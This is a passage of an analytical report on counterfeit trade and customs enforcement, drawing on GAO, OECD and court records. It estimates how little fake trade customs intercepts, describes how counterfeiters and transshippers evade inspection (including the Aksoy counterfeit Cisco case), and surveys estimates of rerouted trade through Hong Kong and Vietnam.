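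4. They convert the factors into scores between 0 and 1, using logarithms so that a few extreme values do not dominate. They then multiply the product score by the economy score for every pair, such as shoes from a particular country. The result ranks trade flows by how likely they are to contain fakes.
5. A ranking has no units, so they need at least one real percentage to anchor it. They take this from interviews with customs officials, who judge what share of the worst flow is fake. The other flows scale down from there, and multiplying each share by the value of imports gives the total.

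Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country's shoes score 0.9 and its toys 0.45. If officials think a quarter of the shoes are fake, the method puts the share of fake toys at half that, or an eighth. If the country exports $4 billion of shoes and $8 billion of toys, the estimate is $1 billion of fakes in each category, or $2 billion in total. If the officials had said 10% instead of 25%, the total would have been $0.8 billion. The total is directly proportional to the officials' estimate for shoes, which cannot be checked against seizure data.

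Because the anchor comes from the worst flow, any exaggeration there also inflates the estimates for every other flow. The $467 billion is therefore better read as an upper limit than as a central estimate.

### The objection that seizures show where officers look

The first three steps depend on which shipments officers choose to inspect, and they do not choose at random. If they open more shoe boxes, they find more fake shoes, and shoes get a higher factor even if the trade has not changed. GAO could not determine whether American seizures were representative of the fakes entering the country or only of the "counterfeit products that CBP detected".

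A single operation can distort the seizure record. Footwear accounted for 1% of the value of American seizures in fiscal 2004, 10% in 2005 and 41% in 2006. In 2006 customs officers and investigators seized 77 containers of fake Nike Air Jordans and one of fake clothing, worth about $19 million in all. Without those containers, the footwear share would have been about a third. The cigarette share fell from 44% in 2003 to 10% in 2005, after which CBP stopped listing cigarettes separately. These swings were probably too fast to reflect changes in what Americans bought.

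Where goods arrive also affects how likely customs is to stop them. Of the more than 300 American ports of entry, ten accounted for 73% of the value seized between 2001 and 2006. GAO compared seizures with imports at the 25 ports that handled the most goods of the kinds counterfeiters copy. The port with the highest seizure rate had the smallest volume of such imports, while several of the busiest ports had rates well below average. Smugglers may prefer some ports, but such a wide gap suggests that enforcement effort also varied. In the EU, seven countries accounted for 90% of the items detained in 2024, including those found inland.

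The method reduces this problem in two ways. It pools records from many countries, which dilutes the habits of any one customs service, and it uses shares, so a general increase in inspections does not raise the estimate. Neither helps if most services look for the same things. About 62% of the fakes that customs services seize come from China or Hong Kong, according to the OECD. Officers who know this will inspect more Chinese parcels, and their finds will then raise China's factor again. China is very likely the largest source anyway, but the records cannot show how much inspection has exaggerated its lead.

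Seizures and import statistics also cover different goods. The OECD found that about 65% of seizures come from small parcels and mail, while containers carried on ships account for about 18% of the value seized. Import statistics mostly describe commercial freight. CBP told GAO that it had no import values for the vast majority of parcels at courier and mail facilities, because senders did not have to file a customs entry. Step 2 therefore divides a figure made up largely of parcels by one that mostly leaves them out.

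None of this shows that the estimate is too high, because the method can also undercount. If officers never open a category of goods, they will find no fakes in it, and the method will score it near zero. The OECD notes that counterfeiters copy fertiliser, food and car parts as well as shoes, and officers may give the first three less attention than shoes.

### Dividing seizures by the estimate

Customs stopped €1.5 billion of fakes at the EU's border in 2024, equal to about 1.5% of the roughly €99 billion shipped to the EU in 2021.

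€1.5 billion ÷ €99 billion = 1.5%

Using the 2025 border figure, the share stopped is 2%. The difference in years matters less than the difference in prices. The Commission values detained goods at retail prices, while trade estimates use the much lower values that importers declare. If a genuine item's shop price is four times its import value, the 1.5% falls to about 0.4%. But if the true value of fake imports were a quarter of the €99 billion, the 1.5% would instead rise to 6%.

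American figures show how much valuing seizures at retail prices can distort estimates of the share of fakes that customs stops. The United States imports about $3.3 trillion of goods a year. If 2.3% of them are fake, which is the world average, that is roughly $76 billion of fakes. Seizures of $2.4 billion in fiscal 2023 would then mean that customs stopped 3%, and the $7.4 billion of fiscal 2025 would mean 10%. But the number of seizures rose by only 28% over those two years. Officers are unlikely to have become three times as effective, so most of the apparent gain probably comes from the kinds of goods they happened to seize and the prices of the genuine versions.

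The same European data give a rough detection rate. With inland finds included, the fakes detected in 2024 were valued at €3.8 billion, or 3.8% of estimated fake imports, and the share rose to 6.4% in 2025. Both percentages are too high, even apart from the retail prices, because some of the fakes that police find inland were made in the EU. Customs officers often detain labels and packaging that arrive separately, which counterfeiters use to make goods look as though they came from an EU factory.

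### What random examinations found

A random sample avoids the bias that comes from officers choosing which shipments to examine. CBP's Compliance Measurement Program picked shipments at random and examined them for breaches of any trade law. GAO reports that officers did about 287,000 of these examinations in fiscal 2000, 2001 and 2003 to 2005, and found intellectual property violations in about 0.06% of them, or roughly 170 shipments.

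With 170 finds, chance alone would rarely move the measured rate outside 0.05% to 0.07%. If the examinations were sound, about one shipment in 1,700 contained fakes.

GAO also calculated that the value of seizures in fiscal 2005 was 0.02% of the value of imports in the product groups that counterfeiters tend to copy, such as clothing, shoes and electronics. Comparing this percentage with the random sample gives a very different estimate of how much customs stops than comparing it with the OECD's share.

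- Against the random sample, 0.02% ÷ 0.06% suggests that customs stopped about a third.
- Against the OECD share, 0.02% ÷ 2.3% suggests that it stopped a little under 1%.

Both calculations compare shares of different totals. The 0.02% is a share of the types of imports that counterfeiters tend to copy, while the 0.06% and the 2.3% are shares of all imports. According to GAO's figures, CBP seized $93 million of goods in fiscal 2005, when total imports were about $1.7 trillion, so seizures were about 0.0055% of all imports. Using that share lowers the first answer from a third to about 9%, and the second from 0.9% to about 0.24%.

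The correction also answers CBP's main objection to GAO's figure. CBP said the product groups were too broad because they included furniture, which smugglers seldom use, and plain T-shirts, which have no trademark to copy. Narrower groups would have raised the 0.02%, but GAO's choice of groups no longer matters once every percentage refers to all imports.

The sample counted shipments but the seizure figure counted dollars, so comparing shipments with shipments provides a check. CBP made 8,022 seizures in fiscal 2005, when importers filed nearly 30 million entry summaries. That is a rate of about 0.027%, almost half of the sample's 0.06%. But about 78% of seizures in those years came from air transport, including mail and courier parcels that mostly had no entry. Leaving out all air seizures lowers the rate to about 0.006%, a tenth of the sample's. This excludes too many seizures, because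 ordinary air cargo does have entries, so by this method the share of counterfeit shipments that customs stops is somewhere above 10%.

The comparison fails for later years. In fiscal 2016 CBP seized 31,560 shipments, about 0.1% of the just over 32 million it processed. If the rate from the old random sample still held, customs would have stopped more fakes than there were. By then parcels from online shops had changed the trade, so a sample from the early 2000s no longer represents it.

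Even for its own time, 0.06% is probably too low, because an examination does not always reveal a fake. CBP uses "exam" for anything from a review of the paperwork to a full unpacking, and officers decide how many boxes in a container to open. Some counterfeits are so good that the trademark owner has to do research to tell them from genuine goods. GAO also heard of cases in which officers seized goods but the examination record listed no problem.

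If the examiners recognised only one fake in five, the true share was 0.3% and customs stopped about 2% of the trade by value. For the sample to match the OECD's 2.3%, the examiners would have had to miss 97% of fakes, which seems too many even allowing for paperwork reviews. More likely, they missed many fakes and the OECD figure is also too high for the kind of freight they sampled.

### Parcels and test purchases

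Later checks found far higher shares of fakes, but in narrower groups of goods. In July 2019 CBP began Operation Mega Flex, a series of short, intensive inspections of parcels from China and Hong Kong at large international mail centres. CBP reported that more than one in ten of the inspected parcels contained counterfeits or other contraband.

This is around 200 times the rate in the old random sample, probably mostly because CBP inspected the part of the trade where it expected the most trouble. Its figure also combines fakes with drugs, unsafe goods and other contraband. The operation still suggests that a parcel from a high-risk source is much more likely to contain a fake than a commercial shipment is. Calculating an interception rate would require knowing how many fakes CBP seized from the same stream of parcels on ordinary days.

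For a 2018 report, GAO investigators used false identities to order 47 items from third-party sellers on popular shopping websites. The trademark owners tested the items and found that 20 were counterfeit.

| Product | Bought | Counterfeit |
|---|---|---|
| Shoes | 15 | 0 |
| Travel mugs | 9 | 6 |
| Cosmetics | 13 | 13 |
| Phone chargers | 10 | 1 |
| Total | 47 | 20 |

GAO's 43% figure depends on which products it bought. It deliberately chose four that counterfeiters often copy. None of the shoes it bought were fake, while all of the cosmetics were. People sometimes quote the figure as the share of all goods sold online that are fake, which GAO's purchases can't show.

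Trademark owners, who know their own products best, judged every item in the test purchases, which makes the purchases more reliable than the border samples in that respect. But the purchases are almost no help in measuring how much customs stops, because they can only include goods that got through customs or that someone made or assembled inside the country. If customs had stopped 90% of the fake mugs, the remaining 10% could still have filled the websites.

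For a reliable estimate of the share it stops, customs would have to draw parcels and containers at random on arrival, have trademark owners test the contents, and count ordinary seizures from the same stream in the same units. None of the samples above meets all three conditions.

### The likely interception rate

The table puts the calculations together, with the corrected version of each American figure beside the original.

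| Seizures | Estimate of all fakes | Implied interception rate | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU border, 2024 | OECD and EUIPO, EU imports in 2021 | 1.5% | Retail prices divided by import values |
| US, fiscal 2025 | OECD and EUIPO world share, applied to US imports | About 10% | The same, with very expensive brands |
| US, fiscal 2005 | OECD and EUIPO world share in 2021 | 0.9%, or 0.24% corrected | Sixteen years apart; the world share may not fit |
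| US, fiscal 2005 | Random examinations | 33%, or 9% corrected | Examiners miss fakes; few parcels |

The figure of a third rests on mismatched percentages, and correcting it brings the value-based estimates to about 10% or less. Of the remaining errors, retail pricing and missed fakes make customs look more effective than it is, while an inflated total for the trade makes it look less effective. The most reasonable estimate is perhaps 1% to 5% by value. That range is a judgement about which errors matter most, and the evidence is also consistent with a rate of 0.5% or 10%.

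An average rate also hides differences between types of shipment. Customs presumably stops a much larger share of containers of fake branded shoes from known offenders than of single fake chargers sent by post, but no published figures give the two rates separately. The OECD reports that screening has become harder as parcel numbers have grown, and that authorities in its member countries often give counterfeits a lower priority than drugs, tax evasion and national security.

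The evidence is much firmer that most counterfeits get through. Even the uncorrected comparison with the random sample, which gives the highest share stopped of any value-based calculation, implies that customs misses two-thirds of the trade.

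## Why do relabelled goods pass inspection?

Most counterfeits get through because no officer opens the box. Customs services examine only a small number of the millions of shipments, and they choose them mainly by what the sender has written on the papers and packaging. Relabelling changes this information by altering a good's marks, serial number, packaging or declared description.

A carton of fake Cisco switches, the devices that connect computers in a network, has to get past US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) on its way from Hong Kong to Florida. Government auditors have examined CBP's methods several times.

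### How CBP chooses what to open

Before the carton arrives, the carrier sends CBP a manifest, which lists the cargo. GAO's 2007 audit gave the deadlines as 24 hours before loading for ships, four hours before arrival for air cargo, and between 30 minutes and two hours for trucks and trains. The sender supplies the description on the manifest and can call the switches anything. GAO reported in 2018 that international mail generally came with no advance data. According to GAO, CBP began a programme in 2019 to get more data on small packages, and by July 2020 it was using the data to judge which ones might contain fakes.

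Computers then compare the data with a list of warning signs. In the early 2000s CBP's main system for this was Cargo Selectivity. Specialists in Los Angeles wrote criteria based on recent seizures and tips from industry, and the system flagged any commercial shipment that matched. It could use only a few data fields and mainly looked for known or suspected offenders, so a trader with a new company name and a harmless description of the goods would not match the criteria. The specialists also had to keep the criteria narrow, because every false alarm delayed a lawful importer and added to the ports' workload.

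The counterfeit criteria in CBP's Cargo Selectivity system produced only about 3% of the agency's counterfeit seizures in fiscal 2003 to 2006, and about 10% of their value. Criteria that CBP had written for other purposes, such as terrorism, produced roughly as much again. The figures are low partly because the system did not cover post or courier parcels. But even if all the seizures from the counterfeit criteria had been among the 22% made outside air transport, they would have been only about one in seven of that group.

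CBP has since tried several other tools. In 2005 and 2006 it tested a statistical model that used past seizures to look for unknown offenders. The model sometimes flagged the trademark owners' own shipments, and the ports recorded the results so poorly that CBP could not tell how well it worked. By 2018 CBP had two such models, one for sea freight and one for express parcels, which score how likely each shipment is to contain fakes. Staff can also write "user-defined rules" that alert officers to anything unusual in a manifest.

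The rules accounted for only 1% of counterfeit seizures in fiscal 2018 and 2019 and 0.8% in 2020, according to *DHS and CBP Should Improve Intellectual Property Rights Management and Enforcement* (2022), an audit by the inspector general of DHS, CBP's parent department. The earlier 3% figure measures a different tool, so the drop does not show that targeting got worse. CBP had no data on how officers had found the other 99%, so the scoring models may have done better than the rules. The inspector general wanted CBP to decide when an officer's private search should become a formal rule that CBP could evaluate. CBP refused, saying that it already had guidance on this.

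Most seizures probably start with an officer's own judgement. Officers search manifests, look over packages in warehouses, and pass on tips from colleagues and trademark owners. The results depend heavily on who is looking. One officer routinely picked out fishing goods after buying a counterfeit reel online. One port disbanded a seven-person trade team in fiscal 2004 to work on security, and an official there said seizures fell as a result. In fiscal 2016, teams that CBP sent to ten ports for 11 short operations made almost 2,700 seizures, nearly 9% of the national total. The operations targeted places and seasons where fakes were expected, so an ordinary shift would find fewer.

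### From the open box to the seizure

Suppose an officer picks out the carton. A scan can reveal contents that differ from the declaration, but this carton holds network switches, as its label says, and they differ from genuine ones only in who made or altered them. The officer then has five days to detain the goods or let them go, and may send a sample to an import specialist. The specialist can consult manuals from trademark owners or ask the owner directly. Since 2016 a law has explicitly allowed CBP to share certain details with owners before completing a seizure. This works best for owners who have recorded their trademarks with CBP, and not all have.

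Even an officer who is sure the goods are fake has reasons not to seize them. CBP estimated that one seizure takes 50 hours of work and costs more than $2,000. Getting the importer or courier to abandon the goods takes 2.5 hours and costs about $100. At New York's JFK airport, the inspector general's staff watched officers process 2,231 fake handbags, shoes and other items. The work took 41 days and required 138 photographs.

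Five of the 15 ports in the audit used alternatives to seizure, and two of them did so for any counterfeits worth less than $75,000. Some officers returned the goods to the sender, who could mail them again. CBP kept no central record of these cases, so officers at other ports could not learn from them. CBP told the inspector general that it had issued a new policy in March 2022 and that its targeting system could now record such cases.

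### How counterfeiters get round the checks

The simplest tactic is to split a large order into small parcels. In 2007 some CBP officials told GAO they suspected counterfeiters of doing this, but CBP had not analysed the question. In fiscal 2015 and 2016, courier and postal parcels made up about 90% of counterfeit seizures, partly because more people were shopping online. Splitting an order limits the trader's losses if a parcel is seized. It also uses up officers' time, because CBP takes roughly as long to process a parcel as a container with hundreds of fakes.

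Counterfeiters also ship goods and labels separately. A plain mug infringes nobody's trademark, so an officer can open the box and find nothing wrong. Workers in the United States then attach the labels near the buyer. CBP seized 572 shipments of fake labels and tags in fiscal 2016, just under 2% of its counterfeit seizures. Attached to finished goods, they would have been worth more than $17 million at genuine prices. The chip smugglers in New Jersey instead covered Nvidia's real trademarks, because the brand would have exposed the shipments.

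A false description can pass a quick look inside the container. In August 2006 officers at the port of Norfolk, Virginia, found fake Nike shoes in a refrigerated container, behind the jellyfish and salt kelp listed on its manifest. An inspector who checked only the front rows would have found what the manifest described. Smugglers can also give a false destination. The 77 containers of fake Air Jordans that officers seized that year had entered at Los Angeles and crossed Arizona, supposedly on their way to Mexico. They travelled partly under the in-bond system, which lets cargo leave the port of arrival before customs processes it.

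The *Long Beach indictment* (2019) describes a bolder way to evade inspection, even after CBP had chosen the right containers. CBP usually examines sea cargo at some distance from the dock. A group allegedly hired truck drivers to take the selected containers from the Port of Los Angeles to its own warehouses, where others broke the security seals and removed the contraband before CBP could inspect it.

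### Onur Aksoy's counterfeit Cisco equipment

The counterfeit case closest to AI chip smuggling also involved computer hardware, front companies and false serial numbers. From 2013 Onur Aksoy, who lived in New Jersey and later in Florida, ran Pro Network, which sold fake Cisco equipment to hospitals, schools, government agencies and the military. He pleaded guilty in June 2023 to conspiracy and mail fraud. Most of the details below come from the U.S. Department of Justice's indictment, *United States of America v. Onur Aksoy* (2022).

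His suppliers in China and Hong Kong took older or cheaper Cisco devices, some of them discarded, and altered them to pass as newer, more expensive models. They installed pirated software, added parts that defeated Cisco's authenticity checks, and printed new labels, boxes and manuals. Cisco had already given many of the serial numbers to other products, so an officer who checked one of those numbers would have found that it was real.

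Pro Network had to check serial numbers itself. Cisco sells support contracts for individual serial numbers, so a customer whose number already had a contract would have become suspicious. Aksoy's staff looked the numbers up on Cisco's website, using an account in the name of a supposed Bolivian business. In August 2019 they noticed that two boxes in their stock had the same serial number. "How the hell did we not catch that?" one of them wrote. An officer with only one of the boxes could not have noticed the duplication. Copied serial numbers also made the dummy servers in the Supermicro case convincing, and they are one argument for tracking goods electronically.

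The suppliers split large orders into parcels and sent them on different days. One explained to Aksoy in December 2017: "Consideration of the customs risk, the goods separation." Aksoy gave one of two undeliverable Ohio addresses for some shipments. Once CBP had cleared the parcels, he had the courier redirect them to his warehouse in Florida, so a search of incoming cargo for the warehouse's address would have missed them.

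CBP still seized about 180 of Aksoy's shipments between February 2014 and April 2022. They contained about 860 devices, an average of fewer than five per shipment. CBP sent a notice after every seizure, and Aksoy kept many of the notices in a binder marked off limits to unauthorised staff. He answered some of them under the false name Dave Durden. He often kept ordering from the supplier whose goods CBP had just seized.

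Cisco sent Aksoy at least seven letters demanding that he stop, and he had his lawyer reply to some of them with forged invoices. Amazon deleted his listings and closed some of his storefronts, but he had about 15 storefronts on Amazon, at least ten on eBay, and at least 19 registered companies. In November 2014 he told a colleague that someone had warned him he might go to jail, and he agreed when the colleague pointed out that "they haven't put you in jail in the last 5 years".

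The case is unusual because investigators know roughly how much CBP missed. Pro Network sold about 61,310 counterfeit devices through Amazon alone.

860 ÷ (860 + 61,310) = 1.4%

The true share that CBP stopped must be lower, since Aksoy also sold through eBay and directly to customers. His Amazon sales brought in nearly $50 million, or about $800 a device. At that price, the seized devices would have brought in about $700,000, compared with his total revenue of at least $100 million. The share stopped was therefore at or below the bottom of the likely range for counterfeits in general, which is 1% to 5% by value.

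Undercover agents received devices they had bought from Pro Network in February 2018 and December 2019, according to the U.S. Department of Justice complaint. In July 2021 agents searched the warehouse and seized 1,156 fakes. Two more companies joined Aksoy's group the following month, and CBP seizures continued until April 2022. An agent swore the complaint against Aksoy on 29 June 2022, more than eight years after the first seizure.

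In May 2024 a judge sentenced him to 78 months in prison and a $40,000 fine, and he agreed to pay Cisco $100 million in restitution. By then investigators had found his devices in systems supporting American fighter jets (U.S. Department of Justice, *CEO of Dozens of Companies Sentenced to 78 Months in Prison*, 2024).

### Remarked electronic components

Counterfeiters also relabel single components. In remarking, they remove the printed marking from an old or cheap chip and print the marking of a better one in its place. GAO's *DOD Supply Chain* (2012) defines counterfeit parts as ones whose identity or pedigree someone has misrepresented, so a genuine part with an invented history can count. GAO found suspect parts on sale on internet purchasing platforms.

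The Senate Armed Services Committee looked at the US military's supply chain in 2009 and 2010 and found 1,800 cases of suspect parts, involving more than a million parts in total. It held a hearing in November 2011 and published its findings in May 2012. Suspect parts were found in the Navy's P-8A Poseidon aircraft, according to AINonline's *Senate Inquiry Finds Widespread Counterfeit Components* (2012), and in the mission computers of a missile defence system, according to Nextgov's *More than a million fake parts suspected in defense supply system* (2012). The parts were suspected rather than proven fakes. The often-quoted figure that 70% of them came from China is based on only about 100 cases that the committee traced.

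These parts got past people with far more technical knowledge than a customs officer. The committee blamed the Defense Department and its contractors for failing to detect, test or report them. A December 2011 law required the Pentagon to develop ways of tracing parts to their source and testing them. A port officer, who has a few days to check a shipment and must know about hundreds of other products, can hardly be expected to spot a well-remarked part by eye.

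### What a trader loses by sending many shipments

Suppose customs has a 1.5% chance of stopping any one shipment, about the rate in Aksoy's case. A trader who sends 50 shipments then has a 47% chance (0.985⁵⁰) of getting them all through, and a 53% chance of losing at least one.

1 − 0.985⁵⁰ = 0.53

On average, though, customs stops only 0.75 of the 50 shipments.

| Shipments sent | Chance of losing at least one | Average number lost | Average share of goods lost |
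|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5% | 0.015 | 1.5% |
| 10 | 14% | 0.15 | 1.5% |
| 50 | 53% | 0.75 | 1.5% |
| 200 | 95% | 3 | 1.5% |

Suppose the trader has $1 million worth of goods. Sending them all in one container means a 1.5% chance of losing everything. Sending them in 50 parcels worth $20,000 each makes some loss more likely than not, but the chance of losing more than three parcels is under 1%. The average loss is $15,000 either way. Splitting the goods makes a ruinous loss very unlikely, but customs will almost certainly notice the trader sooner or later.

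This assumes that every shipment runs the same risk. The risk should rise after a seizure, because customs then has a name, an address and a supplier to look out for, but a trader can lower it again by using a new company for the next parcel.

### What happens after a seizure

Customs learns from a seized parcel only that one person sent a few fakes to one address. To discover a scheme, someone has to compare the parcel with other seizures, visit the address, or obtain the bank records and emails behind it. This rarely happens. The DHS Office of Inspector General found that federal investigators took up fewer than 1% of CBP's counterfeit seizures each year from fiscal 2017 to 2020. CBP did not track the cases it referred to them.

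If investigators chose one seizure in 100 at random, the trader with 50 shipments would have less than a 1% chance of facing an investigation. A trader with 180 seizures, like Aksoy, would have an 84% chance. In practice investigators prefer repeat offenders, but they have to know that the seizures involve the same trader. CBP sent its notices about Aksoy's parcels to him, his companies or his employees, depending on whose name was on the shipment.

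Teams assigned to make these connections have had more success. In 2012, CBP set up a unit at one port to link shipments to the same importers and build cases against them. GAO reported that the unit made 293 counterfeit seizures in fiscal 2015 and 2016, which led to 22 criminal investigations and 25 arrests, or about one investigation for every 13 seizures. In Operation Chain Reaction, which targets counterfeit chips in government supply chains, investigators opened 19 criminal cases and made 103 seizures in fiscal 2016.

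Both ratios are far above 1%, though part of the gap has other causes. The port unit's seizures were worth more than $1.1 million on average at the price of genuine goods, so prosecutors had more reason to take an interest. In an operation like Chain Reaction, some seizures probably resulted from investigations rather than prompting them.

CBP has also tried checking importers' records after goods enter the country. It selected 41 companies for such audits in fiscal 2005 and 2006, and by early 2007 it had completed 23. The auditors found that some companies had imported fakes that were already on sale or in their warehouses, and CBP imposed penalties of $5.7 million on four of them. GAO judged that audits work better on established importers than on people who set out to deceive customs.

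CBP can fine an importer up to the retail price of the genuine goods, or up to twice that for a repeat offence. According to GAO's figures, it has collected almost none of these fines.

| Fiscal year | Penalties imposed (millions) | Collected (millions) | Share collected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | $52.0 | $0.5 | 0.90% |
| 2002 | $65.0 | $0.3 | 0.48% |
| 2003 | $45.0 | $0.4 | 0.91% |
| 2004 | $442.9 | $0.5 | 0.11% |
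| 2005 | $423.9 | $0.4 | 0.10% |
| 2006 | $136.6 | $0.6 | 0.45% |

Over the six years, CBP collected about $2.7 million of nearly $1.2 billion in penalties, or 0.23%. Some of the shortfall was deliberate, because CBP can reduce or cancel a penalty at an importer's request, and prosecutors sometimes give one up in exchange for evidence in a criminal case. In other cases, CBP could not find the people responsible.

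In 2006 CBP told its ports not to impose penalties that they were unlikely to collect. The amount imposed fell by two-thirds, but the share collected stayed below 1%. These figures are 20 years old, and the inspector general's 2022 audit did not update them. The difficulty remains, because CBP cannot collect a penalty from an importer who used a false name such as "Dave Durden".

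## How do transit countries and shell companies hide the real buyer?

A false name can hide one importer. Smugglers who move goods in bulk usually also use a transit country and a company, so that the route and the buyer or seller look innocent on paper.

Counterfeiters use transit countries to hide where goods come from, while chip smugglers use them to hide where goods are going. Fakes made in China may reach Europe with papers from Singapore, and servers bound for China may leave Taiwan with papers that list Malaysia as the destination. In both cases, the customs officer sees only one leg of the journey and has to guess the rest.

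### The routes of counterfeit goods

When customs officers seize a parcel, they record where it was last shipped from, which may not be where the goods were made. The OECD found that about 90% of global seizures from 2017 to 2019 came from China, Hong Kong, Turkey, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. China and Turkey have large clothing and shoe industries, while Hong Kong, Singapore and the Emirates mostly trade such goods rather than make them.

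In *Mapping the Real Routes of Trade in Fake Goods* (2017), the OECD and EUIPO tried to separate producers from transit points by applying statistical filters to customs seizure records for ten product groups. Roughly, an economy that ships many fake handbags counts as a producer if it also has a large handbag industry, and as a transit point if it mainly re-exports handbags. The study identified Albania and Ukraine as key transit points for fakes entering the EU, according to Petosevic's *EUIPO and OECD Identify Albania and Ukraine as Key Transit Points*.

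The filters can't settle every case. The OECD and EUIPO's brochure on the study maps the trade in fake electronics and labels some economies "undetermined". When a record shows only the last shipping point, a parcel that went from China to Dubai and then to Albania appears to come from Albania. The OECD has since reported that the pandemic and recent geopolitical tensions made consistent routes hard to identify, which weakens any risk score that relies on where a parcel came from.

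### Free trade zones

Many transit points contain free trade zones, areas where companies can store, repack and re-export goods with lower taxes and fewer customs checks. BOIP, the trademark office for Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg, says there are more than 3,500 worldwide. Most of their business is lawful, but a company that can repack goods out of customs' sight can also change the labels and papers.

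In 2018 the OECD and EUIPO tested whether economies with more free trade zones export more fakes. They used data from half a million customs seizures, according to Just Style's *Free trade zones used to traffic counterfeit goods*, and compared the value of each economy's fake exports with the number and size of its zones. According to slides by EUIPO (2018), one additional zone went with a 5.9% rise in the value of fake exports. A 1% rise in the number of firms in the zones went with a 0.29% rise, and at that rate doubling the number of firms would go with a rise of about 22%. A 1% rise in the number of employees went with a 0.21% rise.

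Criminals surely use the zones, and the OECD's director of public governance called this "clear evidence" that they do, but the study measures an association. Governments build zones where trade is already growing, and more trade of every kind brings more fakes. Weak controls could also produce both zones and fakes, which is one reason to look beyond zones. *Why Do Countries Export Fakes?* (OECD and EUIPO, 2018) also covers corruption and the quality of government. The value of fake exports is an estimate based on seizures, so it would also rise if officers paid more attention to cargo from zones.

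### Missing imports

Economists can study hidden trade without relying on seizures by comparing two countries' customs records. A lawful shipment should appear as an export in one country's records and an import in the other's. If Hong Kong records $100 of chairs leaving for China, Chinese customs should record about $100 of chairs arriving, plus a little for freight and insurance. If Chinese customs records $60, someone has probably misreported the shipment.

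Fisman and Wei (2003), in *Tax Rates and Tax Evasion*, made this comparison for 1,663 products that Hong Kong exported to China in 1998. The gap between the two figures was about 3% larger for each extra percentage point of tax that China charged on a product, counting both the tariff and value-added tax (VAT). If Chinese customs recorded $90 of every $100 of a product taxed at 20%, the estimate implies that it would record only about $50 of every $100 of a product taxed at 40%.

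Most of the missing goods seem to have crossed the border openly under a false description. Fisman and Wei compared closely related products in the customs code, such as different kinds of furniture, and found a larger gap when an importer could save money by declaring the goods as a similar product with a lower tax. In 1996 the average gap for the most heavily taxed kinds of furniture was 64% larger than for the least taxed kinds. In 1997 China taxed all furniture at the same rate, and the difference shrank to about 3%. After accounting for mislabelling, Fisman and Wei found no sign that importers under-reported total quantities.

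The furniture case is strong evidence because the law changed while the products stayed the same. It shows how evasion responds to tax, but the total amount of evasion is much harder to estimate from the data. On average, China recorded more imports from Hong Kong than Hong Kong recorded as its own exports. Hong Kong forwarded more than five times as many goods from other places as it exported of its own, and Chinese customs apparently counted some of the forwarded goods as Hong Kong's. Some Taiwanese exporters added to the confusion by naming Hong Kong as the destination, because Taiwan did not allow direct trade with China at the time.

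### Hong Kong as a channel for evasion

China charged the same tariff on American goods whether they came directly or through Hong Kong, so the detour had no legal tax advantage. *Outsourcing Tariff Evasion* (Fisman, Moustakerski and Wei) measured the share of 29 countries' exports to China that went through Hong Kong between 1996 and 2001. The share averaged about 23%, and was 0.29 percentage points higher for each extra percentage point of tariff on a product.

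The average tariff was about 19%, so evasion accounts for an estimated 19 × 0.29 = 5.5 of the 23 percentage points, or almost a quarter of the trade through Hong Kong. That is the high end of what the data support. When the economists looked only at how the same product's share changed as its tariff changed, the 0.29 fell to 0.17 or 0.11, depending on the method, which puts evasion at about 14% or 9% of the trade.

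Legitimate middlemen might also handle more high-tariff goods for some other reason, so the economists looked at products that were almost entirely exempt from tariffs and gave traders little to evade. For these products, the link between tariffs and the detour disappeared. An earlier draft, *Offshoring Tariff Evasion*, reports the same test on goods sent through Singapore, where there was less scope for evasion, and it also found no link.

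Hong Kong's advantage was its agents, who knew how to get goods into China without paying the full tariff. A 1997 US Department of Agriculture report, quoted by the economists, put the price of moving a 40-foot container of fruit from Hong Kong to a nearby mainland city through "unofficial channels" at $4,000 to $6,000. The agents also needed corruptible officials at the Chinese border. Chip smugglers have an easier task there because Chinese customs does not enforce American export controls.

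### Goods rerouted through Vietnam

In 2018 the United States put heavy tariffs on Chinese goods but not on the same goods from Vietnam. Vietnam's exports to the United States then rose from $49 billion in 2018 to $102 billion in 2021. Some of the increase was probably Chinese goods with Vietnamese labels, and some came from factories that had moved to Vietnam.

To tell them apart, *Exports in Disguise?*, by Iyoha, Malesky and colleagues, uses records of individual shipments. For each narrowly defined product, they compared what a place imported from China with what it exported to the United States in the same quarter, and counted the smaller amount as rerouted. If a province imported $3 million of chargers from China and exported $5 million of chargers to the United States, they counted $3 million as rerouted. They did this for the whole country, each province and each firm.

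| Area compared | Share of exports to the US counted as rerouted, 2018 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole country | 15.1% | 18.2% |
| Province | 5.8% | 7.4% |
| Single firm | 1.4% | 1.8% |

Estimates of how much trade is rerouted through Vietnam differ tenfold depending on the area measured. The whole-country figure is too high because it can count unrelated imports and exports of the same product as rerouting. For example, clothing makers in two provinces used the wool yarn that Vietnam imported from China, while a Swiss-owned factory in a third province spun most of the yarn that Vietnam exported to the United States. The single-firm figure is too low because smugglers can import through one company and export through another. American customs found, for instance, that a cabinet importer had evaded tariffs through a group of firms that all operated in Long An province.

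Iyoha and colleagues prefer their province-level estimate, which attributes 8.8% of the growth in Vietnam's exports to the United States to rerouting, over the 21.1% they would get from national totals. Firms with Chinese or Hong Kong owners accounted for more than half of the rerouting that the tariffs caused, and newly founded firms accounted for nearly all of it. New foreign-owned companies are also common in the chip cases, but being new and foreign-owned is a weak warning sign by itself, since most such firms in Vietnam were building real factories or running real businesses.

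Zou and Gong (2026) used firm-level records in *Just passing through?* and found both relabelled goods and real processing in Vietnam, with different timing for each. Vietnamese firms bought more parts locally after the tariffs, but many of those parts contained Chinese components. How much work it takes to make a Chinese product Vietnamese is partly a legal question.

This is why estimates for the whole United States differ so much. The White House's *The Great Transshipment Scam* (2026), a polemical report that blames China for most of the problem, collects five such estimates.

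| Source | Annual value | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs | $40 billion | Rerouting only, in 2023 |
| Council of Economic Advisers | $60 billion | Products whose trade shifted from China to a third country after the 2018 tariffs |
| Exiger | $75 billion | Midpoint between suspicious shipments found and a guess at the total |
| Commerce Department | $109 billion | The whole fall in imports from China, for products that other countries supplied more of |
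| Altana | $303 billion | Goods passing from a first factory through an intermediary to the United States |

The highest estimate is more than seven times the lowest. The White House concedes that the five estimates are not comparable and that the highest may include goods that a factory really transformed on the way. The Commerce Department also adapted the Vietnam method, looking for the same product entering and leaving the same region in the same quarter. It found that $67 billion in goods was rerouted through Mexico, India and Vietnam in 2025.

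### What trade data can and cannot reveal

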